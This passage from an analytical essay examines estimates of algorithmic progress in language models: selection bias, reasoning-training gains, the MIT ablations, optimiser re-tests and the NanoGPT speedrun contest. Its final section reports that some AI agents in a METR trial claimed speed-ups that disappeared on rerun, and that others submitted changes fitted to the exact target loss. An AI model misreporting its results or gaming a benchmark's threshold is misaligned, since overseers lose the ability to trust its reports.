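The 2024 equation assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this assumption can bias the result in either direction. Laboratories decide how large a model to train after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments, so method quality and training run size may be correlated within a single year.

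If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, their models do well for both reasons, but the equation includes only the amount of data, not the quality of each laboratory's methods. It therefore overstates the effect of data, attributes too little of the improvement to the date, and underestimates progress in methods. If laboratories with poor methods instead make up for them with enormous datasets, their results are disappointing for so much data, so the equation understates the effect of data and overestimates progress in methods. Both are plausible. A company with skilled data engineers may have both good methods and a large dataset, while a company that is already ahead may see no reason to pay for a larger one.

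In a simulation, Whitfill set the true rate of improvement at 45% a year. The standard method gave 16.5% when the correlation between data and quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. He warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, since they depend on how much laboratories differ.

For a clue to which bias is at work, he looks at the exponent β, which describes how strongly loss responds to more data. The annual rate of progress is *g*/β, where *g* describes how much loss falls each year with the amount of data held fixed. Controlled experiments, in which methods don't vary, give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If the experiments are right and *g* is unchanged, the estimated rate of progress is about nine times too high. This error applies to the growth rate, so a threefold saving each year would shrink to about 13%. Ho has called this potentially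 a devastating rebuttal.

Part of the gap probably has a simpler cause. The preferred version of the 2024 equation leaves out *E*, the loss that no amount of data can remove. An equation without *E* has to fit the total loss, which falls by a smaller percentage than the removable part, so β comes out lower even if laboratories choose their datasets at random. *g* comes out lower for the same reason, and much of the error cancels in *g*/β. Ho and colleagues report that including *E* made little practical difference to their halving times. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass and says that the two exponents could differ for many reasons. His general objection still holds, and we can't determine the direction of the bias from the models in the data.

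A related difficulty is that compute and methods both improved throughout the period. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their forecasting model that investment in compute also leads to better methods. If so, slower growth in compute would also slow the improvement of methods, and a forecaster couldn't extrapolate the two contributions separately.

### How much reasoning training added

The 2024 estimate excludes training after pre-training, and the later ones mostly miss it because companies publish little about the compute it uses. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Epoch AI tried to measure the most important recent change in this later training.

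The researchers collected the benchmark scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models and fitted a sigmoid curve, which gives an expected score for any amount of compute. They then compared GPT-4o with o1, assuming that o1 is roughly GPT-4o with reasoning training added. They used the curve to find how much compute an ordinary GPT model would need to match o1's score, and divided that by the compute used for GPT-4o. This ratio, the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9 on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions.

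They repeated the calculation on two sets of mathematics problems and with other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Outsiders don't know whether each reasoning model was built from the model paired with it, and o3 in particular may have been built from a different one.

Reasoning models also generate more reasoning text before they answer, which raises their scores but uses more compute for each query. Even with its extended thinking mode off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and turning the mode on increases its output another 10 to 20 times. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without this mode and attributed the gain about equally to reasoning training and longer reasoning. The two effects multiply, so a tenfold total gain would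 mean roughly threefold from each. The split is imprecise because turning the mode off doesn't remove all of the extra output.

Another problem makes the estimate too low. Newer GPT models had better pre-training methods as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes all of their improvement to compute. This makes extra compute look more effective than it is, so the curve underestimates how much compute GPT-4o would have needed.

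The gain also varies by task. About a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning barely raised scores on GeoBench, which asks a model to guess where a photograph was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Mathematics improved a lot, probably because software can check the answers and companies put a lot of effort into it. A gain of 10 on mathematics and 1 on locating photographs can't be combined into one figure for how much better the methods have become.

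### Compute multipliers and double counting

On some tests, reasoning therefore helped about as much as the largest and rarest of Amodei's "compute multipliers", which are about 10. A multiplier of 2 means that a company can reach a given score on a programming test for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei discusses reasoning separately, as a change of paradigm. In 2020 his team estimated the total improvement from better methods at about 1.68-fold a year, and by 2025 he guessed that it had risen to about fourfold.

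Amodei can see the private results of a leading laboratory, which is a good reason to take his guess seriously. But he doesn't list his multipliers or explain how he combined them, so outsiders can't check the total. A fourfold improvement each year would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes allows for slower progress in the early years and still reads Amodei as implying at least 3,000-fold. Byrnes doesn't believe that Transformers have improved anywhere near that much, and he goes through his five groups of improvements to see where such a gain could have come from.

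For the core learning algorithm, he estimates less than a tenfold gain since 2018 beyond the Transformer itself, or about 30% a year. Techniques for long documents seem very important to him, but he doesn't know how to quantify them. Engineering for particular chips might improve efficiency 20-fold over a hasty first version, or threefold over one that engineers have already worked on for months. These gains are limited because each chip has a maximum speed and a stored number needs at least one bit. Better data has a large effect of unknown size. He gives no figure for the last group, which includes reasoning and training on human preferences.

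So he suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice. Besides the case of a company that buys more chips and then restores their efficiency, he gives an example about numerical precision. Suppose a new chip calculates faster with less precise numbers, and engineers adapt the training program to use them, which cuts the cost by a factor of 1.3. An analyst who counts this as a better method and also counts the chip's higher speed per dollar has counted the same saving twice.

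A commenter gave Byrnes figures that support his point about chips. The training run for Google's PaLM achieved 46% of its chips' rated speed in 2022, and the one for Llama 3.1 achieved 38 to 43% in 2024. Engineers did a lot of work in between, mostly to cope with larger clusters. To an outsider, this looks like growth in compute with no improvement in methods.

Other parts of the case against Amodei's number are weaker. Some commenters thought he meant the fourfold figure to apply only to 2025, when far more people were working on the problem than in 2018. Others had assumed that his multipliers included better data. Byrnes also relies heavily on a study of methods up to mid-2023, and the commenter with the chip figures listed more than a dozen later techniques from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. He estimated that one of them, a new procedure for adjusting parameters called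 Muon, gave about a twofold improvement by itself. After such comments, Byrnes raised his estimate for the core algorithm from three to five times to ten times.

### Better data or better algorithms

Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. He compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3, which performs far better despite having a nearly identical design and training procedure. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 also learned from a huge amount of artificial mathematics, code and question-and-answer text, much of it similar to the tasks in benchmarks. As further evidence, he notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion a year.

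His claim would explain why the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't look different enough to account for the estimated gain in efficiency, which puzzled Ho. The models appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold gain each year would make the newer model's methods about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI now attributes much of the gain to better data, but Ho isn't sure that data can explain enough of it, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and artificial data still find very fast progress.

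Training on worked mathematics problems can greatly improve a model's score on a mathematics test while barely changing how well it predicts Wikipedia. Estimates based on loss on a fixed text, like the one from 2024, therefore probably miss most of the gain from specialised data. Estimates based on benchmarks include that gain, which may partly explain why they are higher.

Even when comparing just two models, it can be hard to tell whether better data or better methods explain the difference. The commenter who listed the newer techniques pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, matched two model families from 2023 on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of their compute. The gain came from neither distillation nor artificial data, so he took it as evidence of better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's dataset had about 20 times as much text from books. DeepMind may also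 have had better methods that it kept secret, and the published information doesn't show whether data or methods explain the gain. The case also illustrates Whitfill's objection, since the older model was more efficient.

Some readers thought an MIT study of individual improvements, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), supported Millidge, because the methods it tested didn't account for the whole 2024 estimate. A co-author replied that the study doesn't claim data filled the gap. It measured loss rather than performance on useful tasks, and nobody understands very well how the two are related. In his view, many specific changes have led to different gains in ability, which are hard to add up in the same units.

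Millidge has proposed a more direct test. He suggests training a 2022 design and a 2025 design, each once on 2022 data and once on 2025 data, with the same compute each time, and comparing the four results. He would bet that the change in data made more difference than the change in design.

### Many steps or few

All these estimates measure total improvement, and the same total can come from very different sequences of advances. A fourfold improvement each year could come from eight 1.2-fold gains a year, two doublings a year, or one tenfold gain every 20 months. Over a decade, a smooth curve through the results would look about the same in each case.

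Ho and colleagues looked for large steps by adding a term for the Transformer to their equation. They estimated that the Transformer was equivalent to about 7 times as much compute, with an interval of 3 to 46. That would be about a fifth of all progress in methods since 2014 on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years' worth. They also tested whether the rate of progress had changed after certain dates and found a pronounced difference only for the start of 2017. But they had too little data to detect smaller changes, and they caution that their model can't reliably measure single innovations.

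Their Transformer term also assumes that the new design lowers loss by the same percentage at every size. If its advantage over the older designs grows with compute, the date effect can continue after people stop inventing new methods. In Byrnes's hypothetical example, the field switches to Transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of its models until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage grew tenfold over those years, the standard analysis would count another tenfold improvement in methods, though nobody had improved them. The MIT study found that most of the gains it measured did come from a few scale-dependent changes.

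One of Byrnes's readers objected that the 2024 data includes many Transformers from different years. If two of them used the same compute and the later one was no better, the equation should show no progress between them. This is right in principle, but later models were usually also larger, and the reader agreed that this makes the results very noisy. Epoch AI has since accepted that much of the measured progress may come from using more compute with a handful of inventions. Ho and colleagues had already suggested in 2024 that experiments are a better way to measure what a single invention contributes.

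## Experiments that remove one improvement at a time

An ablation removes one component to measure directly what it contributes, instead of inferring this from release dates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (November 2025, since revised), by Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT, reports ablations of several of the best-known changes to language models from 2012 to 2023. The team wanted to find which inventions account for the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues' estimate. Most of the inventions they tested made little difference, and they attribute most of the gain to two changes whose value grows with compute.

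### Taking a small Transformer apart

The team started with a tiny Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, a seventeenth as many as AlexNet had, and gave it the refinements that most recent models share. They then replaced one refinement at a time with its older equivalent. They trained each version with at least three learning rates (the learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each training step), because a rate that suits the newer part might not suit the older one. They compared how much compute each version took to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version reached. That loss is poor, since it means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 200 equally likely tokens.

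| Newer part | Older part | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer's calculation | Normalisation after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a training procedure with a separate step size for each parameter | SGD, with one step size for all | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between words | The original Transformer's position signal | 1.44 |
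| SwiGLU neurons, in which one signal scales another | GeLU neurons | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Recent schedules for lowering the learning rate | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

Each change was worth less than a doubling of compute. The combined gain was also smaller than the individual gains would predict. The team built a "retro" Transformer with the older normalisation, position signal, neurons and schedule all at once. Multiplying the individual gains predicts that the modern version should be 3.55 times as efficient, but the measured figure was 1.33. The team made the same comparison with an LSTM, the recurrent network that was standard before the Transformer, and measured a gain of 7.9 against a predicted 21.7. Both predictions are about 2.7 times too high, as one would expect if overlap among the refinements caused both errors.

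Gundlach and colleagues suggest an analogy with cars. An engine from a Ford Model T would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the parts around it wouldn't fit it. Someone who swapped old parts into a modern car one by one would therefore overestimate how much each new part contributed.

The size of the overlap depends on how one measures it, though. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes. Individual training runs give 2.7 for the same comparison, much closer to the predicted 3.55.

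### How the advantage grows with size

The team next trained the modern Transformer, the retro Transformer and the LSTM at a range of sizes. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. For each design they took the best loss at each level of compute *C* and fitted a scaling law:

loss = 1.9 + *A* / *C*ᵅ

The 1.9 is the loss that no model could remove, and α measures how quickly the rest falls as compute grows. The experiments gave an α of 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

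If two designs have the same α, the better one saves the same proportion of compute at every size. If their exponents differ, the saving changes with size. To find out how, we can set the two losses equal and solve for the compute that the LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with compute *C*. Divided by *C*, that is proportional to

*C*^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about *C*^0.39

Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4. Over the range the team tested, that advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold. The modern Transformer's advantage over the retro one grows by only about a tenth for each tenfold increase in compute. The team therefore treats the value of the refinements as fixed and the value of moving from LSTMs to Transformers as strongly dependent on scale.

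Earlier findings conflict on whether designs differ in this way. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that Transformers also have a steeper scaling law than LSTMs on speech. But Hestness and colleagues found in 2017 that two kinds of recurrent network had the same exponent, and in 2022 Bansal and colleagues found little difference among several translation designs, including a hybrid of LSTM and Transformer. The last two studies measured how loss falls with more data, though, and neither compared a plain LSTM with a plain Transformer.

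### Adding up to 3,360

To explain the historical gain, the team extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a large model in 2023 according to a trend line through notable models. They estimate that, at this scale, moving from LSTMs to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain and Chinchilla scaling, which rebalanced model size and data, gave another 3.7-fold gain.

The 3.7 comes from a calculation with published formulas. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised developers to use most of any extra compute to add parameters. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, and they trained a model called Chinchilla this way. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that DeepMind's formula for loss was right and used it to calculate how well each rule would do. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, OpenAI's rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained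 on 43 billion tokens. DeepMind's formula gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, and a model balanced that way could match the larger one's loss with 3.7 times less compute. This gain also depends on scale, because at large budgets OpenAI's rule moves further from the best balance as compute grows.

The move to Transformers contributed a 352-fold gain and the rebalancing a 3.7-fold gain, or about 1,300-fold together. The total reconstructed gain is 3,360-fold, so everything else contributed about 2.6-fold. Because these factors multiply, the team compares their logarithms. On that scale, the move to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gain and the rebalancing for 16%, or 88% together.

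The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. The first version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gave 6,930-fold, as does its abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which would leave only about a threefold gap. Because the total differs by about a factor of two between versions, its closeness to 22,000 shouldn't persuade anyone. A co-author has said that the main results would matter even if the total were ten times too high or too low.

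Both changes brought large gains without being wholly new methods. The rebalancing only changed the ratio between two quantities that every developer already had to choose. It was a variation on existing practice, but it had a larger effect than all the tested refinements together. The Transformer, too, was mostly a combination of known parts. The team swapped the whole LSTM for the whole Transformer, so the experiment doesn't show which of those parts made the scaling law steeper or whether it took all of them. Someone who counts the parts separately could attribute the same 352-fold gain to several ideas.

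### One old change that looks like yearly progress

In Byrnes's hypothetical case, the field switches to Transformers and afterwards only makes its models larger. The fitted exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as *C*^0.39, so it would rise by about 70% a year if compute grew fourfold each year. An analyst who compared each new model with an LSTM would count that rise as yearly progress in methods.

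The rate also depends on the baseline, which the team calls reference-dependence. They consider a series of ever-larger "mixture of experts" models, which are Transformers divided into many sub-networks. Only a few sub-networks process each token, so a model can have far more parameters without using more compute per token. Measured against LSTMs, methods appear to improve by about 63% a year. There is no improvement relative to ordinary Transformers, which the team assumes are half as efficient as the mixture-of-experts models at every size. Both figures are correct for the same models, but extrapolating the 63% would predict further gains over LSTMs, which nobody at the frontier uses any more.

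At a fixed amount of compute, the historical gain is much smaller. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, compares two figures from the first version of the MIT paper. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold for models that grew with the frontier but only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At constant compute, efficiency therefore doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the gain still came from the move to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved only about 20-fold over a decade at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Chips improve about 32-fold in ten years if their performance doubles every two years, so a developer with a very small budget may have gained more from better chips than from better methods.

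### How far the curves extend

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so an estimate for 2023 extends the fitted curve to more than 100,000 times as much compute. The statistical error in the fitted exponents is very small, at most 0.001, but it measures how closely the small models follow the curve, not whether larger models would stay on it.

The team tested how much the exponents matter by making the gap between the Transformer and LSTM exponents 25% wider or narrower. The total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold when they kept the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and from 17-fold to 2.16 million-fold when they let the results at small sizes change too. The same two changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. I would therefore treat 3,360 as a very rough number, but I am more confident that most of the gain came from a few changes, provided the LSTM had a fair test.

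The comparison may not be fair to the LSTM. The team tuned the LSTM's learning rate at many sizes and found that adding a second layer or dropout made it worse. But its training signal reached back only 32 tokens at a time, a setting taken from earlier research, while the Transformer could learn from all 128 tokens in each passage. The team also says that more thorough tuning at every size might improve the LSTM's scaling. Researchers spent years working out how best to scale Transformers, and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs.

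The original Transformer results offer a rough check at an intermediate size. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compared the compute used by the translation systems of 2017. The smaller Transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and did at least as well as a rival that used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, a gain in compute efficiency of about 23-fold. The larger one roughly matched a group of rival networks that used about 50 times as much compute. According to Forethought, the first version of the MIT paper extrapolated a gain of about 91-fold at the compute of the 2017 Transformer. By this comparison, the extrapolation is two to four times too high, though the task and some of the rivals were different.

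In his February 2026 review for Epoch AI, Ho gives the MIT study's main idea considerable weight, partly because there was already evidence that some designs scale better than others. But he calls the extrapolation heroic, and points out that a gap that widens between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ FLOP could stop widening at 10²⁰. He would like to see the experiment run at larger scales, though he understands the team couldn't afford that.

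### Whether small refinements keep their value

The MIT team ran the modern and retro Transformers at many sizes but didn't do so for each refinement separately. Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, tested individual changes at two sizes. They also worked in the opposite direction, adding newer parts to a plain version of GPT-2. They trained every version for 50,000 steps and counted the steps each took to reach the plain model's final loss.

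| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| All three together | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

In this experiment the gains almost multiplied. The product of the first three is 3.65 for the smaller model and 1.92 for the larger, close to the measured 3.48 and 1.80. The overlap the MIT team found may therefore depend on which parts researchers combine and whether they add them to a plain model or remove them from a finished one.

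Sanderson and colleagues classify layer normalisation and rotary encoding as independent of compute because both helped at both model sizes. But the combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the gain probably doesn't keep shrinking at that rate, since developers of large models still use these techniques. The runs also stopped after about a twelfth of the steps of full training, so part of the gain may have been faster early learning.

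The last two rows concern methods that save memory or computation on long texts. Multi-query attention shares keys and values among several sets of attention weights, and sparse attention compares each position with only some of the earlier ones. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that these methods harm small models but neither help nor harm larger ones. But the figures for the larger model are inconsistent. Both methods ended with a lower loss than the plain version, so by the paper's own definition their gains should be at least 1.

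Counting operations misses the benefit of FlashAttention, which left the number of operations unchanged but cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes because the chip spent less time moving data. A company that pays for chips by the hour would consider that a large improvement.

### Later inventions

The MIT study stops in 2023 and leaves out Muon and the other techniques that the commenter on Byrnes's essay listed, such as training a model to predict several tokens ahead and compressing the keys and values it stores. A co-author agreed that recent inventions such as Muon and reinforcement learning are important, but said they fall outside the period covered by the estimate the study set out to explain.

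Mixture of experts is a more direct problem, because the study includes it with an assumed 2-fold gain. Forethought cites two papers that found larger gains, about 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. A commenter on *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the MIT team's online summary, drew a similar conclusion from a third paper. There the gain was 3-fold when an eighth of the model is active at a time and 6-fold when a thirty-second is, but developers have to train on three or six times as many tokens per active parameter to get it. The commenter argued that many comparisons miss this because the mixture-of-experts and dense models are trained on the same amount of data.

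The size of the gain varies across these results, but they suggest that mixture of experts is a third scale-dependent change. This would support the team's broader claim that a method's value depends on compute, but it would also make it less likely that two changes account for almost all of the improvement.

### Better data and useful tasks

The MIT study measures only loss and includes no experiments with different datasets. Ho thinks it therefore misses much of what has improved. Models became more capable over the year before he wrote, although training compute grew little. Better data could explain that, but scale-dependent methods can't easily do so, because they need more compute to become more valuable.

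Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment much like the one Millidge had proposed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public dataset and one public recipe for building and training a model. They trained models using different combinations of recipe and dataset, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice. Over the whole period, newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold improvement and newer datasets gave a 12-fold improvement.

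Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect to a dataset effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But they estimate that changing both together gives 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Measured in compute, the gains seem to overlap a good deal, as the refinements did in the MIT experiment.

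The dataset gain may also shrink in larger models. Most of the newer datasets are carefully filtered selections from the same collection of web pages. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can learn from almost anything and does worse if filtering makes it repeat the same pages too often. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, found that filtering helps at low compute but that with enough compute it is best not to filter. The 12-fold figure therefore can't be assumed to hold for frontier models. The experiment also didn't test artificial data or text written by paid experts.

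Patel and Han also suggest that small experiments undervalue refinements to the model. In a large training run, the numbers inside the network can grow out of control, memory can run out, or training can become too slow to finish. Much research on model design aims to prevent these failures. Changes in where normalisation happens, for example, may save little compute in a model that would have trained anyway, but a much larger model might not train at all without them. If so, many small refinements made it possible to use the compute that gave the Transformer its estimated 352-fold advantage. In an ablation on a model with a few million parameters, that gain would appear to come almost entirely from the Transformer rather than the refinements.

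### If compute stopped growing

The MIT team says in its summary that apparent algorithmic progress may come from compute scaling "rather than many incremental innovations". On this view, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow progress because models would stop growing and existing methods would stop becoming more valuable. It would also make new methods harder to find. A design with a steep scaling law can look useless in a small experiment, and a laboratory that can't run a larger one may discard the design. Ho suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 on human preferences or for reasoning would probably have been a waste of time.

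Readers of the summary drew opposite conclusions about what better methods could achieve without more compute. One argued that, apart from the two large changes, the improvements had been small and their returns might already be diminishing. Another replied that if two changes in scaling produced 91% of the progress (the first version's figure for 2025), nobody can know what a third would do.

Forethought shows how scale-dependence could support either side. It might mean slower progress at constant compute, since the historical rate was lower than people thought. But if each increase in compute makes new methods worthwhile, the methods available at today's scale may be more or less valuable than earlier ones, and the historical rate is a poor guide to their value. Two large changes in about a decade are too few to estimate how often such changes occur.

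## Re-testing small improvements and adding them up

Researchers who propose a refinement usually test it themselves, and they tend to tune their own method more carefully than the older one. When other researchers repeated many of these comparisons on equal terms, much of the claimed improvement disappeared. But in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, entrants have made training more than 30 times faster, mostly through small changes that each had to pass a strict test.

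### Early re-tests

In 2017, Gábor Melis and colleagues at DeepMind used the same automatic search to find good training settings for the LSTM and two newer recurrent designs. The LSTM, by then 20 years old, did better than the two newer designs, which had been thought to surpass it.

In 2020, Davis Blalock and colleagues at MIT reviewed 81 methods of pruning, which removes connections from a neural network so that it needs less computation to run. According to JPT's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real*, the inventors all claimed their methods were better but had rarely compared them properly, and Blalock's team found no clear evidence of improvement over ten years. Poor comparisons can also hide real progress, so pruning may have improved somewhat. There was stronger evidence of a lack of progress in recommendation systems, such as those used by streaming services. Another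 team rebuilt seven systems based on neural networks and found that six did no better than much simpler, older methods that the team had tuned.

Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested dozens of modifications to the Transformer in 2021, all in the same codebase. Most didn't help much. The exceptions included SwiGLU neurons, RMSNorm and mixture of experts, which most developers have since adopted. But the team kept the plain Transformer's training settings, so a modification that needed different settings would have looked worse than it was.

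### Optimisers after equal tuning

An optimiser is the procedure that determines how the parameters change at each training step. Many recent papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard one. The twofold gain that Byrnes's commenter attributed to Muon is a typical example. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared Muon and nine other optimisers with AdamW.

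Each optimiser has several settings, such as the learning rate and the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero. The team took one setting at a time, tried a range of values, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They went through the settings repeatedly until nothing helped, and did this separately for each optimiser at several model and dataset sizes. They then fitted a curve for AdamW's loss as a function of the number of training tokens *D*:

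loss = *α* · *D*^(−*B*) + *β*

If another optimizer reaches some loss with 10 billion tokens, and the curve implies that AdamW would need 13 billion, the other optimizer's speed-up is 1.3.

Much of the claimed advantage over AdamW came from tuning AdamW badly. Several earlier papers had used the learning rate from GPT-3's recipe, and changing that one number made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Giving every optimiser the same settings isn't fair either, because the best weight decay was about 0.6 for an optimiser called Lion but 0.1 for AdamW. Comparisons partway through training can also mislead, because the ranking sometimes changes as the learning rate falls towards the end.

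With equal tuning, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon and the other leading optimisers were about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to 520 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that larger size, a 2016 variant of AdamW was about as fast as Muon, and the average score on ten benchmarks was 67.0 for the model trained with Muon and 67.2 for the one trained with AdamW. The team predicted from 16 training runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

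That prediction is for a model nearly six times larger than any Wen and colleagues trained, and for a fairly small dataset. The advantage of optimisers like Muon grew when a model of a given size was trained on more data, and companies often use much more data than they did. Semenov and colleagues, who ran a similar re-test at the same time, ranked two other optimisers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update to its parameters.

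The Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 chose Muon for models hundreds of times larger than 1.2 billion parameters. They presumably found it useful, but we can't infer from their choice how much compute it saved. Even a 1.1-fold speed-up would be worthwhile on an expensive training run. But even if gains kept their full value when combined, a developer would need about seven of that size to double efficiency, compared with two 1.4-fold gains.

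### The contest to train a small GPT-2

The NanoGPT speedrun tests whether small gains add up. Jordan (2024) founded the contest and sets out its rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*. Contestants try to beat the fastest time for training a network to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. They can change almost anything except the text. Because results vary from run to run, they must submit enough runs to show at the 1% significance level that the network reaches the target. The starting program took 45 minutes to train a GPT-2-style model of 124 million parameters.

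Contestants usually build on the current record, so a new change has to help on top of the earlier ones. They measure each step against the previous record, so the steps' gains multiply to the total by definition, unlike the separate gains in the MIT ablations, which overlapped.

| Record | Date | Main change | New time, minutes | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | June 2024 | Tuned learning rate and rotary encoding | 31.4 | 30% |
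| 3 | October 2024 | Muon | 24.9 | 21% |
| 7 | October 2024 | Newer version of the PyTorch software library | 12.0 | 8% |
| 12 | November 2024 | FlexAttention, software for faster attention over long texts | 5.03 | 30% |
| 18 | January 2025 | Tighter limit on how extreme prediction scores can be | 3.4 | 5% |

In the contest, Muon made training 1.26 times as fast as the tuned AdamW version before it, and 1.41 times as fast after a week of refinements. In their re-test, Wen and colleagues found similar speed-ups for models of about this size.

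By April 2026, 82 records had been set, and the time had fallen to about 82 seconds, a 33-fold improvement. In June, the company Recursive claimed in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) that its automated research system had lowered the record from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds.

### Whether the gains are getting smaller

The gains became much smaller early on. Records 2 to 19 took less than eight months and saved an average of about 14% each. The next 63 took 15 months and saved an average of about 1.3% each, and none saved more than 8%. But METR (2026) found no further decline in the average percentage gain within this second period.

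Progress over time was much less regular. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025), the record stayed near three minutes from January until July 2025, although contestants had already applied a long list of improvements. It then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds in three months, and by April 2026 it had fallen by a further 40% or more. An observer in June 2025 could easily have mistaken the pause for a plateau.

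METR tried to measure progress against the effort people put in, using a standard economic model of research:

growth rate of *A* = *R* · *A*^(−*β*)

Here *A* is the speed of the training program and *R* is research effort. If *β* were 1, each doubling of speed would double the hours needed for the next 1% gain. METR estimated that a 1% gain took about 16 hours of work throughout the second period, even though the speed roughly doubled, so *β* was close to 0.

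This evidence is weak. Two contributors recalled how long they had spent on six records, and an AI model estimated the hours spent on the others from their code. The model's estimates did not match the contributors' memories well. One contributor also reported about 500 hours of thinking and talking about ideas over a year, which the 16-hour figure leaves out. METR doubts that the time required would stay constant over a wider range of speeds.

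The larger early gains came mostly from known methods. In April, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records, which together gave a 31-fold improvement. Methods imported from papers or software libraries contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing ideas a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest a factor of 1.6. Inventions made up only one of the first 20 records and a third of the later ones. METR later estimated that an invented change takes about eight times as much work per 1% gain as an imported one.

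By METR's classification, shallow and moderate ideas account for about 21-fold of the 31-fold improvement, and deeper ones for the remaining factor of about 1.5. The progress was therefore mostly incremental, both in where the ideas came from and in their effects. But the classification is subjective. METR counts Muon as an invention and a breakthrough, while Jordan traces it to an earlier optimiser called Shampoo, a theoretical paper from 2024 and a mathematical procedure from 1933.

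### Separating real gains from noise

The contestants who spoke to METR spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Real gains of about 1% are hard to distinguish from luck. METR gave AI agents up to $10,000 each in model and chip costs to improve on a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported a series of improvements, but their final programs were no faster than the original when METR ran them again. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 achieved real gains of about 1.5% and 1%, respectively. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth 60% of Claude Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected changes that relied too closely on the exact target loss, such as one that stopped adjusting part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target.

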